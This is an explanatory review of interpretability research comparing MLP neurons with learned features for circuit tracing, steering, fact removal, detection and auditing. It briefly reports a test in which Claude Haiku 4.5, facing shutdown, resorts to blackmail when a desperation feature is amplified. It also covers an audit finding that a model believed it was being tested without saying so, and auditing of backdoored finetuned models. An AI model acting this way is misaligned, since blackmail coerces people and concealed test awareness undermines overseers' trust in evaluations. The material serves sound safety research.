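A transcoder could give the right outputs on ordinary text and still respond wrongly when its input changes. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian at each token with the real MLP's. The transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of d eᵀ over the active features, where e is a feature's encoder direction and d is its output vector. Its similarity to the MLP's Jacobian was about 0.3. Neuron features alone reached about the same value, while all the other features together reached only about 0.05.

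This is a serious problem for tracing circuits, which depends on how changes in one unit affect the next. But slopes describe only small changes, and larger interventions were not tested in the same way.

Many of the other features had also hardly moved during training. In a Top-k transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder direction of the median feature that didn't match a neuron still had a similarity of 0.48 to its random starting value. For features that matched neurons, the figure was close to zero. A direction that training has barely changed depends heavily on its random starting value, which helps explain why such features differ between seeds. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the features that were ever active had moved far from their starting values, whether or not they matched neurons.

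When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoders at the neurons' own directions, training mostly left them there. The share of features whose encoders had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Starting there also made training faster and left fewer features permanently off. However, the matches in such a dictionary can't count as evidence for neurons as units, since the researchers put them there.

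### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

Transcoders reconstruct a layer's output better than pruned neurons do, which had been one of the main reasons to prefer them. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active signed neurons gives an output further from the real one than a constant guess would be, and the model's predictions also get worse. This is probably because Gemma 3 rescales every MLP's output, which enlarges whatever remains after pruning.

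Shabalin and Piotrowski corrected this by training one matrix W per layer and replacing the pruned output y with Wy plus a constant. Every neuron keeps its activation, but W changes all the output vectors in the same way. In several models, this brought the KL divergence from the original model's predictions below that of transcoders, even though the reconstruction was still much worse.

The two measures can disagree because reconstruction error weights every direction in the output equally, while later layers use some directions more than others. Suppose a layer's output is (10, 1) and later layers read only the second number. A description that gives (10, 0) has a squared error of only 1 but loses the number they read, while one that gives (6, 1) has a squared error of 16 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Some of what transcoders reconstruct may also be irrelevant to what the model does.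 Consistent with this, adding more trained terms to the pruned neurons improved their reconstruction but not their KL divergence.

The comparison somewhat favored the neurons, though, because their correction was trained partly to reduce the KL divergence and the transcoders were not. Matching the objectives might shrink the neurons' lead, as it did for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues. The corrected neurons are also no longer exactly the network's own, since 6.6 million trained weights per layer adjust their output vectors.

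### Where learned features do better

Learned features most clearly outperform neurons at recognising specific, rare things. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the unit that best distinguished each pair from text containing only one of the words. The passage that activated this unit most strongly contained the right pair for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons.

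The neurons do contain the information, since a classifier that combined eight of them could recognise the pairs almost perfectly, but no single neuron was devoted to a pair. The transcoder's advantage also depends on its training. For Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 0.6% for neurons, 2.6% for an ordinary Top-k transcoder and 21.7% for one trained to work at several widths at once.

On 113 broader classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or programming languages, single neurons did better on average than single features in all nine comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B, neurons did better on 79 tasks, features did better on 15, and the two tied on 19. The word pairs are a reason for caution about this result too, because a unit can distinguish two sets of examples well without representing the difference between them.

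Learned features also keep their meaning better than neurons do when they are weakly active. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten passages for each of two units and decided which unit a further passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but their scores dropped noticeably more than the features' scores when the passages came from the whole range of activations. So the finding that neurons are as readable as features applies mainly to strong activations. How much this limit matters depends on how much weak activations contribute to the network's computation.

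Neurons may also be inadequate units in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of active features that are neuron features rises from near zero in the first layers to more than half from the middle onwards. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may have more meanings than later ones, which would make them poor targets for a transcoder to copy. In circuits with 10 to 100 active units per token, the public Gemma transcoders also gave more complete explanations than pruned neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski's own transcoders did not.

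### Features built from neurons

A learned feature that matches no single neuron may be a useful mixture of several. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found no neuron in layer 22 that responded only to red. One neuron responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to "red", "ted" and "teddy". Their transcoder, however, had a feature whose strongest examples all contained "red". Its output vector is roughly this sum:

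0.49 × red or transparent + 0.40 × colours + 0.21 × red, ted or teddy + 0.18 × rid, rig or rip

The sum has a similarity of 0.78 to the feature's output vector, compared with 0.58 for the first neuron alone. "Red" is the only word that fits all of the first three neurons, so combining them gives a cleaner unit than any one of them. A different public transcoder had only neuron features for the same prompt, so even in this case the result depends on the dictionary.

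If useful features are small groups of neurons, one can search for the groups directly. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, put an MLP layer's activations into a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and looked for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z defines a feature as a weighted group of neurons, and the method keeps only the largest weights in each column. The matching row of Y gives the strength of the feature's contribution to each token, which can't be negative. A reader can therefore see which neurons make up a feature and which tokens it came from. Multiplying the column by the layer's output matrix gives the feature's output vector.

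The method learned only 100 features per layer, and more than three quarters of them responded more to new sentences about their described concept than to neutral ones. They did about as well on this test as features from much larger public SAEs, and better than features from SAEs of the same size trained on the same data. Features for different weekdays shared a core set of neurons and differed in a few others, and applying the method again merged features for JavaScript and Python into one for programming. But like an SAE, the method starts from random values and requires the researcher to choose the number of features, so it could have similar problems with seeds and width.

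The opposite approach is to divide one neuron into several features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder in which every feature belongs to a neuron and can be on only when that neuron is among the most active. Each neuron had 16 features, at most four of which could be on at once. The unexplained share of the output's variance rose only from 19.5% to 22.1%. But when Claude Sonnet judged whether the groups of passages were distinct, k-means clustering of the layer's activations did at least as well as the transcoder (93% against the transcoder's 92%). Separating a neuron's meanings may therefore not require a trained dictionary.

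Dictionaries may be less useful for mixture-of-experts models. One layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, or about 263,000 signed neurons, which is as many as the features in a typical transcoder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on such a layer, it had features for only about a quarter of the neurons. In Gemma 4 26B, another mixture-of-experts model, the strongest example for the best neuron in the routed experts contained the right word pair 20% of the time. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against using transcoders on mixture-of-experts models. For dense models, they advise against transcoders less than four times as wide as the MLP.

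## Control experiments with each kind of unit

Changing what a model does doesn't require knowing whether a learned feature accurately describes the network. It is enough that acting on the feature changes the intended behaviour without affecting the rest of the model. Researchers have run such tests with neurons, learned features and vectors trained to change behaviour, and the results depend heavily on how they choose the units.

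### The same operation with different vectors

A neuron adds its output vector w to the residual stream r, scaled by its activation. To steer with the neuron, one adds more of that vector:

r ← r + c·w

The researcher picks the strength c. For a feature of an SAE trained on the residual stream, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, write the same step as

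r ← r + α·m·v

Here v is the feature's direction, m is a scale for the feature, such as its largest activation, and α is a steering factor. Setting c = αm turns one formula into the other, so both add a multiple of a fixed vector to the stream. Ablation has this form too. Moving a unit's activation from a to a* adds (a* − a) times its vector, so setting the unit to zero subtracts a times the vector, and tripling its activation adds 2a times the vector. (In models such as Gemma 3, a change in a neuron's activation also passes through the rescaling of the MLP's output.)

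Neurons and SAE features differ in which output vectors they provide and in what determines when they are active. Qwen3-8B has 442,368 MLP neurons, each with its own output vector. An SAE's dictionary has as many directions as the researcher chose to train, and most of them may match no neuron. The network's own weights determine when a neuron is active, while the SAE's encoder determines when a feature is. This second difference matters when an experiment triples a unit's activation, because tripling has no effect on tokens where the unit is off. It doesn't matter when the experiment adds a fixed multiple of the unit's vector at every token, because that doesn't use the neuron's gate or the feature's encoder. For these constant pushes, the dictionary and the model's set of neurons both serve only as lists of directions to try.

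A permanent edit to the weights can also amount to steering. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, analysed an edit that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made to the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra had found that the small model often got stuck in loops on mathematical problems, and changed some of its MLP output matrices to prevent this. The edit was equivalent to pushing activations along one fixed direction, by an amount that depends linearly on the current activations. Adding the matrix u·sᵀ to an output matrix makes the layer add (s·a)u to the stream, where a is the list of neuron activations. The edit worked better still when the team kept the direction u fixed and trained s, the vector that sets the strength, so it can help to control when a push happens as well as its direction.

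### What a fair test holds fixed

Suppose a neuron's output vector has length 0.5 and its largest activation is 6, while a feature's direction has length 1 and its largest activation is 40. If a researcher adds each unit at twice its largest activation, the neuron moves the stream by 6 and the feature by 80. The feature may then look like the better handle only because the researcher pushed harder. *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues single-neuron steering in Qwen3-8B, avoids this problem by setting

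c = ±α·R / ‖w‖

where R is the median length of the stream at that layer. Every push then has length αR, however long or short the neuron's output vector is.

The effect of adding a vector can also change with its strength. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a model for four different tasks when added at four different strengths. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered for a different task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. These results show that success at one strength can't establish what a direction represents, so a comparison of units should cover a range of strengths. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the experiments don't show that neurons or SAE features usually do, though Hewitt doubts that anyone has a good definition of a "natural" direction that would exclude the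 trained ones.

A strong push often makes a model mention the intended concept while ruining its prose. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, handles this by having a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on three things: whether the concept appears (C), whether the response still follows the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The score is their harmonic mean:

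score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If strong steering is rated 2 for the concept and 1 for each of the others, the score is 1.2. If weaker steering is rated 1 for the concept and 2 for each of the others, the score is 1.5. A zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. Following this protocol, Wang and colleagues choose the best strength for each feature on half of the instructions and score it on the other half, so that a lucky choice of strength doesn't inflate the feature's score.

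Even this score leaves out side effects on other tasks, such as whether the steered model can still do arithmetic. It also doesn't account for differences in how researchers choose units. If one unit in ten works for some purpose, trying 20 at random gives an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. A method that tests many features on labelled examples and keeps the best therefore has a large advantage over one that picks a single neuron from its description.

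### Choosing features by what they do to the output

SAE features scored badly on AxBench. The benchmark covers Gemma 2 2B and 9B and takes its concepts from descriptions of SAE features, so every concept had a feature that was supposed to match it. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.89 on average, and LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains few parameters, scored about 0.62. Another method takes the difference between the model's average activations on text with the concept and text without it, and adds that difference to the model's activations. It scored about 0.24, and SAE features scored about 0.17.

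Prompting is hard to beat for making a model talk about something, and someone with only that aim doesn't need internal units. SAE features also steer less well than the difference of averages, which is a bigger problem for dictionaries because both methods add one vector to the residual stream.

This is partly because the benchmark chose features by descriptions of when they are active. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to a pattern in the input from features that have a recognisable effect on the output, and reports that few features do both well. To find the second kind, Arad and colleagues amplified each feature and checked whether the tokens it should promote became more likely. Excluding features with little such effect improved steering two- to threefold, which made SAEs competitive with methods trained on labelled examples.

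In *Steering LLMs?*, a partial rebuttal of AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to select and relabel SAE features, which brought SAE steering close to the benchmark's LoRA result. This shows that the dictionaries already contained good steering directions. However, finding them this way requires labels, and one of the main attractions of an SAE is that it needs none. Labelled examples could instead be used to train a steering vector directly.

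Steering with more features doesn't make up for choosing them badly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking features on three tasks. Steering didn't improve steadily under any of the rankings as more top-ranked features were added. Past some point, the added features did little or interfered with the others.

### Removing facts

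Learned features did better than neurons in the most direct comparison of the two. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B factual questions, ablated units that were active on each question, and measured the fraction of the right answer's probability that was lost. A fall from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, is a loss of 0.75. They also had GPT-4o-mini predict the units' activations and correlated its predictions with the real activations.

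| Units | Probability lost (2B) | Probability lost (9B) | Readability (2B) | Readability (9B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the stream after the MLP | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Features of the MLP | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Features of the stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

In a separate test that fixed the number of units ablated, ablating one feature of the residual stream after the MLP removed about 60% of the probability, roughly three times as much as ablating one neuron.

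The best features in the table have an advantage over neurons because they describe the whole residual stream, whereas a neuron accounts for one small contribution from one layer. Comparing neurons with MLP features is fairer, and the gap is still large. But in the smaller model, features of the residual stream after attention did no better than neurons, so where researchers intervene can matter as much as which kind of unit they use.

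Chen and colleagues also ablated neurons and features differently. They set neurons to zero directly, but to ablate a feature they encoded the activation, set the feature to zero, decoded the rest and replaced the original activation with the result. This removes both the feature and whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the figures measure the features' own effect only if the probability before ablation already reflects that reconstruction loss. General damage from disturbing the activation is a less likely explanation for the effect, because ablating random directions in the same way reduced the probability by only 3–5%.

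They selected neurons using a method from their own earlier work, which looks for neurons responsible for particular facts and which they considered the best available. They note that a single fact typically activates more neurons than features, and can activate 20 or more neurons. When a fact depends on many neurons, ablating any one of them will have little effect, even if each is easy to interpret.

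Chen and colleagues then used learned features to edit a model with FeatureErase, a method for removing private information about people. It succeeded more often than neuron-based methods, held up better when the researchers rephrased the questions, and did less harm to the model's general abilities.

### Neurons chosen for their output vectors

Shone and Dunlap got a much better result with neurons. In November 2026 they reported that neurons' output vectors steer open models about as well as trained methods do. They used no labelled examples. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activate them most, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readouts.

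The J-lens readout probably matters most here because it describes what a neuron adds to the stream. Using it applies Arad and colleagues' lesson to neurons, since a constant push uses only the neuron's output vector. Shone and Dunlap reported in their companion post that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, which also suggests why this might work.

Shone and Dunlap's result is compatible with that of Chen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues removed knowledge from the model, which requires finding every path by which the model can retrieve it. Shone and Dunlap added something, and one vector can be enough for that, even if many neurons normally produce the same effect. A neuron that normally contributes a fiftieth of an effect can produce all of it if one multiplies its activation by 50. Chen and colleagues also chose neurons for their role in retrieving a given fact, while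 Shone and Dunlap could search the whole model for a vector that produced the effect they wanted.

*Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of Qwen3-8B's neurons up and then down and asked the model "Who are you?" It started each push at 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream and reduced it if the reply made no sense. The model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI in 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%. For example, it answered "I am a smallpox virus" when neuron 271 of layer 7 was pushed up.

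These interventions are extreme. Adding a vector as long as the stream itself, at right angles to it, turns the stream by 45 degrees, which no single neuron is likely to do in normal use. The replies are somewhat unstable. When 580 clear cases were rerun under three different batch layouts, 536 came out the same. The catalogue covers only one question, and a language model assigned all the labels. A useful control would measure how often random vectors of the same length turn the model into something else.

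### Removing a misleading cue from a classifier

In the steering experiments, the researcher knows which behaviour to produce. Control is harder when a model has learned to rely on the wrong cue and there are no examples to show it the right one. Marks and colleagues created this problem by training a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier mostly learned gender. It was right only 62% of the time on a test set with both sexes in both professions.

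The SHIFT method first finds the circuit of learned features behind the classifier's decisions. A person then examines the features and ablates those irrelevant to the task, such as features for women's names or pronouns. Here the circuit had 67 features, and the person ablated 55. Ablating them raised accuracy to about 88%. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations, using the same biased examples, raised it to 93%, the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

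For comparison, Marks and colleagues ablated the 55 neurons that contributed most to predicting gender. They found these neurons using balanced data, which SHIFT does not need, but accuracy still reached only about 76%. Before retraining, ablating features chosen automatically in the same way worked as well as ablating features a person had picked.

Features clearly beat neurons in the SHIFT comparison, but the "neurons" were the same coordinates that Marks and colleagues used in their agreement circuits, not real MLP neurons. The comparison provides little evidence about neurons until someone repeats it with the correction that Arora and colleagues made to those circuits.

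SHIFT depends on explanation in a way that ordinary steering doesn't. In the biased training set, gender predicts profession perfectly, so no statistic computed from the labels can separate the two, but a person can do so by noticing which features respond to words like "she".

### Recognising text

A unit can also serve as a detector that flags an input when the unit's activation passes some threshold. The usual alternative is a linear classifier, or probe, which computes w·x + b from an activation vector x and learns w and b from labelled examples. A single SAE feature computes nearly the same thing, but its weights come from training the dictionary. With plenty of good labels, the probe should perform better because it is trained directly on the task.

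Learned features should be most useful when labels are few or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* by comparing probes that use a few SAE features with logistic regression and other standard classifiers on the same activations, across 113 classification datasets. They also tried small training sets, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes won on some datasets, but adding them to the candidates brought no consistent improvement when the team picked the best method for each dataset by its validation score. AxBench also includes a detection test, in which the difference of averages beat SAE features.

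Shone and Dunlap report that the neurons they selected usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally did better than keyword search and similarity search, the natural alternatives for someone with no labels. Neurons are therefore most useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has yet collected examples of it. Learned features could be used the same way, but someone first has to train a dictionary for the model, and absorption can cause a feature that seems to cover the whole concept to miss some cases.

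### Finding what a finetuned model is hiding

Auditors may suspect that finetuning has given a model some unwanted behaviour without knowing which behaviour to look for. Researchers test auditing methods on models they have finetuned to misbehave in known ways.

If the original model is available, a simple comparison with it can reveal what a model was finetuned on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes running both models on the first few tokens of random text and subtracting the original model's activations from the finetuned model's. Adding this difference to the finetuned model's activations, as in ordinary steering, made it write text that resembled the finetuning data, even though the random text was unrelated to that data. The method needs neither a dictionary nor a list of neurons. It may work partly because the training was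 so narrow, since mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data removed most of the trace that finetuning left in the activations.

Shone and Dunlap compared finetuned models with their originals neuron by neuron. They studied models with backdoors (hidden triggers for a behaviour), models that misbehaved broadly after narrow training, and models that had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so an auditor who knows what a neuron did in the original model has a clue to the new behaviour. Neurons helped their auditor find hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap also built methods that look for the behaviour in the weights alone. A dictionary trained on the original model has a disadvantage here, because finetuning may change the activations in ways the dictionary describes badly. In the same study, most methods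 for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it instead of removing it.

A third approach does not use units. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation vector h into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards both for making the rebuilt vector close to the original. The description is the bottleneck, as the short list of active features is in an SAE.

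In Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated these findings with independent methods. On a benchmark in which an AI agent investigates a deliberately misaligned model, agents given the descriptions did better than those given other tools, and could succeed without the misaligned model's training data.

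A text description is easier to use than a list of feature names but harder to check. An SAE's reconstruction is an exact sum of feature contributions, so a reader can see how much each feature adds. A description has no such breakdown, and because training rewards only accurate reconstruction, it could contain false or vague sentences as long as the second model still rebuilds the vector well. A description also doesn't specify a vector for steering, although one could edit the text, rebuild the activation from both the original and edited versions, and add the difference.

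Interpretability teams have been moving towards practical tools of this kind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components and explain how they interact. Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

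### How well readability predicts steering

Wang and colleagues tested whether the SAEs with the most interpretable features are also the best for steering, as they would be if understanding a unit meant knowing how to use it. They used 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each, on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features. For each SAE, they scored how well a language model could use descriptions of 1,000 features to predict where those features were active. They then sampled 100 features and steered with them under the AxBench protocol.

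Across all pairs of SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between readability and steering was 0.298. Kendall's τ is roughly the share of pairs ranked in the same order on both scores minus the share ranked in opposite orders. So the more readable SAE also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

Some of that link may come from sparsity, because sparse SAEs could do better on both scores for separate reasons. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs of similar sparsity, the correlations were these:

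| Active features per token | Correlation between readability and steering |
|---|---|
| about 50 | 0.54 |
| about 80 | 0.35 |
| about 160 | 0.18 |
| about 320 | 0.18 |
| about 520 | −0.22 |
| about 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the correlation in the first row is clearly different from zero. The average correlation is 0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.36. Jørgensen and Hansen add that high sparsity may not be crucial for steering, contrary to what Wang and colleagues found.

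Wang and colleagues next chose features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens, regardless of what the features mean. Steering scores were 52.5% higher than when features were chosen by Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the features chosen by the new method, the correlation between readability and steering score fell to about zero. The drop somewhat overstates how unrelated the two are, because selecting only strong features narrows the range of steering scores, which tends to weaken any correlation. However, Paulo and colleagues had already found that individual features that were hard to describe from the input had slightly clearer effects on the output.

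Two features with nearly the same description can affect a model's output differently. In a small experiment reported in the May 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner separately suppressed two transcoder features in a model that had to name the colour of grass. Both features were active on "green" and directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The results differed because the two features influence different later features. The second influences features for hexadecimal colour codes, and when the model had to give the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

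They then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. Only one feature in each group changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed, and Opus had to rank the features by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means Opus always ranked the right feature first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
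|---|---|
| Passages that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those passages and the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those passages and the later features it influences | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With only the top passages, which are the basis of most published descriptions, Opus did little better than guessing. Goel and colleagues picked groups of features that look alike, so this result doesn't measure how well descriptions work in general. But auditors often have to choose among similar features. For example, Goel and colleagues had several features related to desperation and wanted to know which could make Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test where it learns that it will be shut down. Only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation, and it was the only one that led to blackmail when they amplified it.

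An explanation of a unit is most useful for control when it covers both what the unit adds and what later parts of the network do with it. In the state-capital circuit, for example, changing a group of neurons usually changed the answer in the way the group's role predicted. Most descriptions of neurons and learned features cover only when the unit is active, which the results from the 90 SAEs suggest is a weak guide to steering. Someone who can measure the behaviour they want will usually get better results by testing units directly or training a vector than by relying on these descriptions. Interpreting units is worthwhile when nobody can specify such a measure in advance, as with the biased biographies, where a person had to recognise that a feature was about gender before anyone could decide to remove it.

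## Where counting predictive rules stops being useful

In control experiments, researchers rank units by the effects of changing them. People often rank explanations by a simpler criterion, preferring the description with fewer rules when two predict equally well. A rule is any statement that a reader has to learn separately, such as "this neuron responds to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs". If 200 neurons and 2,000 learned features predict a behaviour equally well, the criterion favours the neurons. This criterion is sensible in some settings, but in a trained network the number of rules can depend more on the researcher's choices than on the network.

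### Predicting with less detail

The idea behind the criterion is older than interpretability research. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, argued that a pattern really exists in data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every bit. One of his examples was the centre of mass. An astronomer can predict the Earth's path around the Sun from the position and momentum of the Earth's centre of mass, without knowing the state of every particle in it.

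Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, turn this into a condition on two theories of the same system. Let a be a detailed state and Φ a map that discards detail. Let E and E′ be the rules that move the detailed and the coarse theory forward in time. The coarse theory emerges from the detailed one if

Φ(E(a)) = E′(Φ(a))

A coarse theory agrees with a detailed one if running the detailed theory and then discarding detail gives the same result as discarding the detail first and then running the coarse theory. Most ways of discarding detail fail this test. For example, if we keep every particle's position but discard its momentum, we can no longer predict where it will go.

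In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell apply a similar standard to language models. They would speak of emergence only where researchers have found coarse internal variables that shorten the description of a model and still predict its behavior, so a sudden jump in a benchmark score alone isn't enough.

Dennett compares lengths rather than simply counting rules, and Carroll and Parola also consider how complicated the map Φ is. Counting rules is a rough substitute for these approaches, and a well-known example shows where it differs from them.

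### What a glider saves

The Game of Life runs on a grid of cells, each live or dead. Under the game's only rule, a cell will be live at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are live now, or if exactly two are and the cell itself is live now. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

Suppose a glider starts near one corner of an empty grid of 1,100 by 1,100 cells, and we want to know where it will be after 4,000 steps. Applying the cell rule to the whole grid takes 1.21 million updates per step, or about 4.8 billion in all. Updating only the block of 25 cells around the glider reduces the total to 100,000. Someone who knows that gliders move diagonally at ¼ cell per step needs only one multiplication, 4,000 × ¼, to find that it will have moved 1,000 cells.

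But besides the rule for flight, the glider description needs a definition of a glider, which Carroll and Parola say is hardly more compact than a list of the cells' states. There are 16 patterns to list, because a glider can travel in four directions and cycles through four shapes in each. The description also needs rules for collisions, whose results depend on the angle and the timing. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides the disturbances that a glider can meet into those that destroy it and those that it survives. The cell rule covers all of these cases.

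A strict count of rules therefore favours the cells. Description length hardly differs between the two levels, because both can regenerate the full 4.8-billion-bit record of the 4,000 steps from a short rule and a starting position that takes about 24 bits to state. The glider does save calculation. To combine rules and calculation in one score, someone has to decide how many extra rules a billion saved updates are worth, and the right answer depends on whether the aim is to state the laws of the grid or to find the glider.

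### What a count takes for granted

In the Game of Life, everyone can at least agree on the number of rules, because the game defines the cells, each cell follows the same short rule, and that rule holds for every starting pattern. Any count of rules needs a fixed vocabulary, rules that are about equally long to state, and a stated set of inputs.

Krakauer and colleagues contrast learned systems with those in physics and chemistry, where complicated behaviour comes from many identical parts that follow simple rules. In a brain or a language model, learning has adjusted every part separately and put information about the world into it. The 10,240 neurons in a layer of Gemma 3 4B share a formula, but each has its own weights, so no single short rule describes the lowest level. There may be no short rule at higher levels either. Krakauer and colleagues describe an extreme case in which training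 gives a system a separate internal part for every regularity in its environment, and no compressed description exists.

The easiest condition to break is that the vocabulary stays fixed. For example, a rule for when the sum of two whole numbers is even takes a table of 100 cases if the only available words are for each number's last digit. With the words "odd" and "even", it takes one rule: the sum is even if both numbers are odd or both are even. Both descriptions are correct, but their lengths differ because their vocabularies do. A researcher makes a similar choice of vocabulary when setting the width of a dictionary, which is the number of features it contains.

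Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, see feature splitting as less of a problem than most researchers do. They point out that it looks like a failure only if one assumes that a network has one true decomposition. A biologist can treat a nerve cell's firing as a single event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. That is a reasonable way to choose a width, but it means giving up the idea that the shorter of two lists must be closer to the truth, because the lists may serve different purposes.

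### Two accounts of addition

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B answers prompts such as "226 – 68 =". For each of the four basic operations, they kept the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 middle and late layers, about 1.4% of the neurons in those layers, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. The model still mostly gave the right answers.

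Many of these neurons seemed to follow simple heuristics. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and promotes numbers in that range, and others respond when the first number is even. Nikankin and colleagues matched a neuron with a heuristic if the prompts that activated the neuron overlapped enough with the prompts the heuristic covers. They classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation this way. When they ablated all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on the prompts it covers fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other prompts. They concluded that the model combines a "bag of heuristics", each of which makes the right answer slightly more likely, rather than running a robust algorithm or memorising answers.

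*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives a much shorter account of a model in the same family, Llama 3.1 8B. It traces addition to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer left accuracy at 86%.

The 28 neurons represent a sum n as a set of angles. For a period T, the angle is 360° × n/T, so numbers that differ by a multiple of T have the same angle. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For 18 + 4 = 22, the period-5 and period-10 groups both encode a remainder of 2, and the period-2 group encodes "even". Each neuron's output vector has a fixed direction, and the activations weight these vectors so that their total points at the correct angle.

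A long-period circle separates distant numbers, but neighbours are easier to distinguish on a short-period one. The angles for 22 and 23 differ by only 3.6° on the period-100 circle, but by 36° on the period-10 circle and 180° on the period-2 circle. When Feucht and colleagues ablated the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

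Gating helps combine the two numbers. For questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number with their gate weights and the other with their input weights, and the activation multiplies the two.

A third account gives a different count. According to *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), Llama 3 8B adds digit by digit, and most of the neurons in the relevant layers belong to the circuit for some digit position.

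| Account | What it covers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | the step in layer 18 that forms the sum | 28 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 16 layers, up to the choice of the answer, for numbers up to 1,000 | 3,200 |
| *Modular Arithmetic* | all neurons specific to a digit position | 60.3% of each relevant layer, or about 8,600 |

The rows describe different things, although the criterion seems to favour the first by a factor of more than 100. Feucht and colleagues leave the other layers running and don't explain how later layers turn the sum into an answer, which is a large part of what the 3,200 neurons do. The 60.3% figure also depends on a threshold for how specific to a digit a neuron must be.

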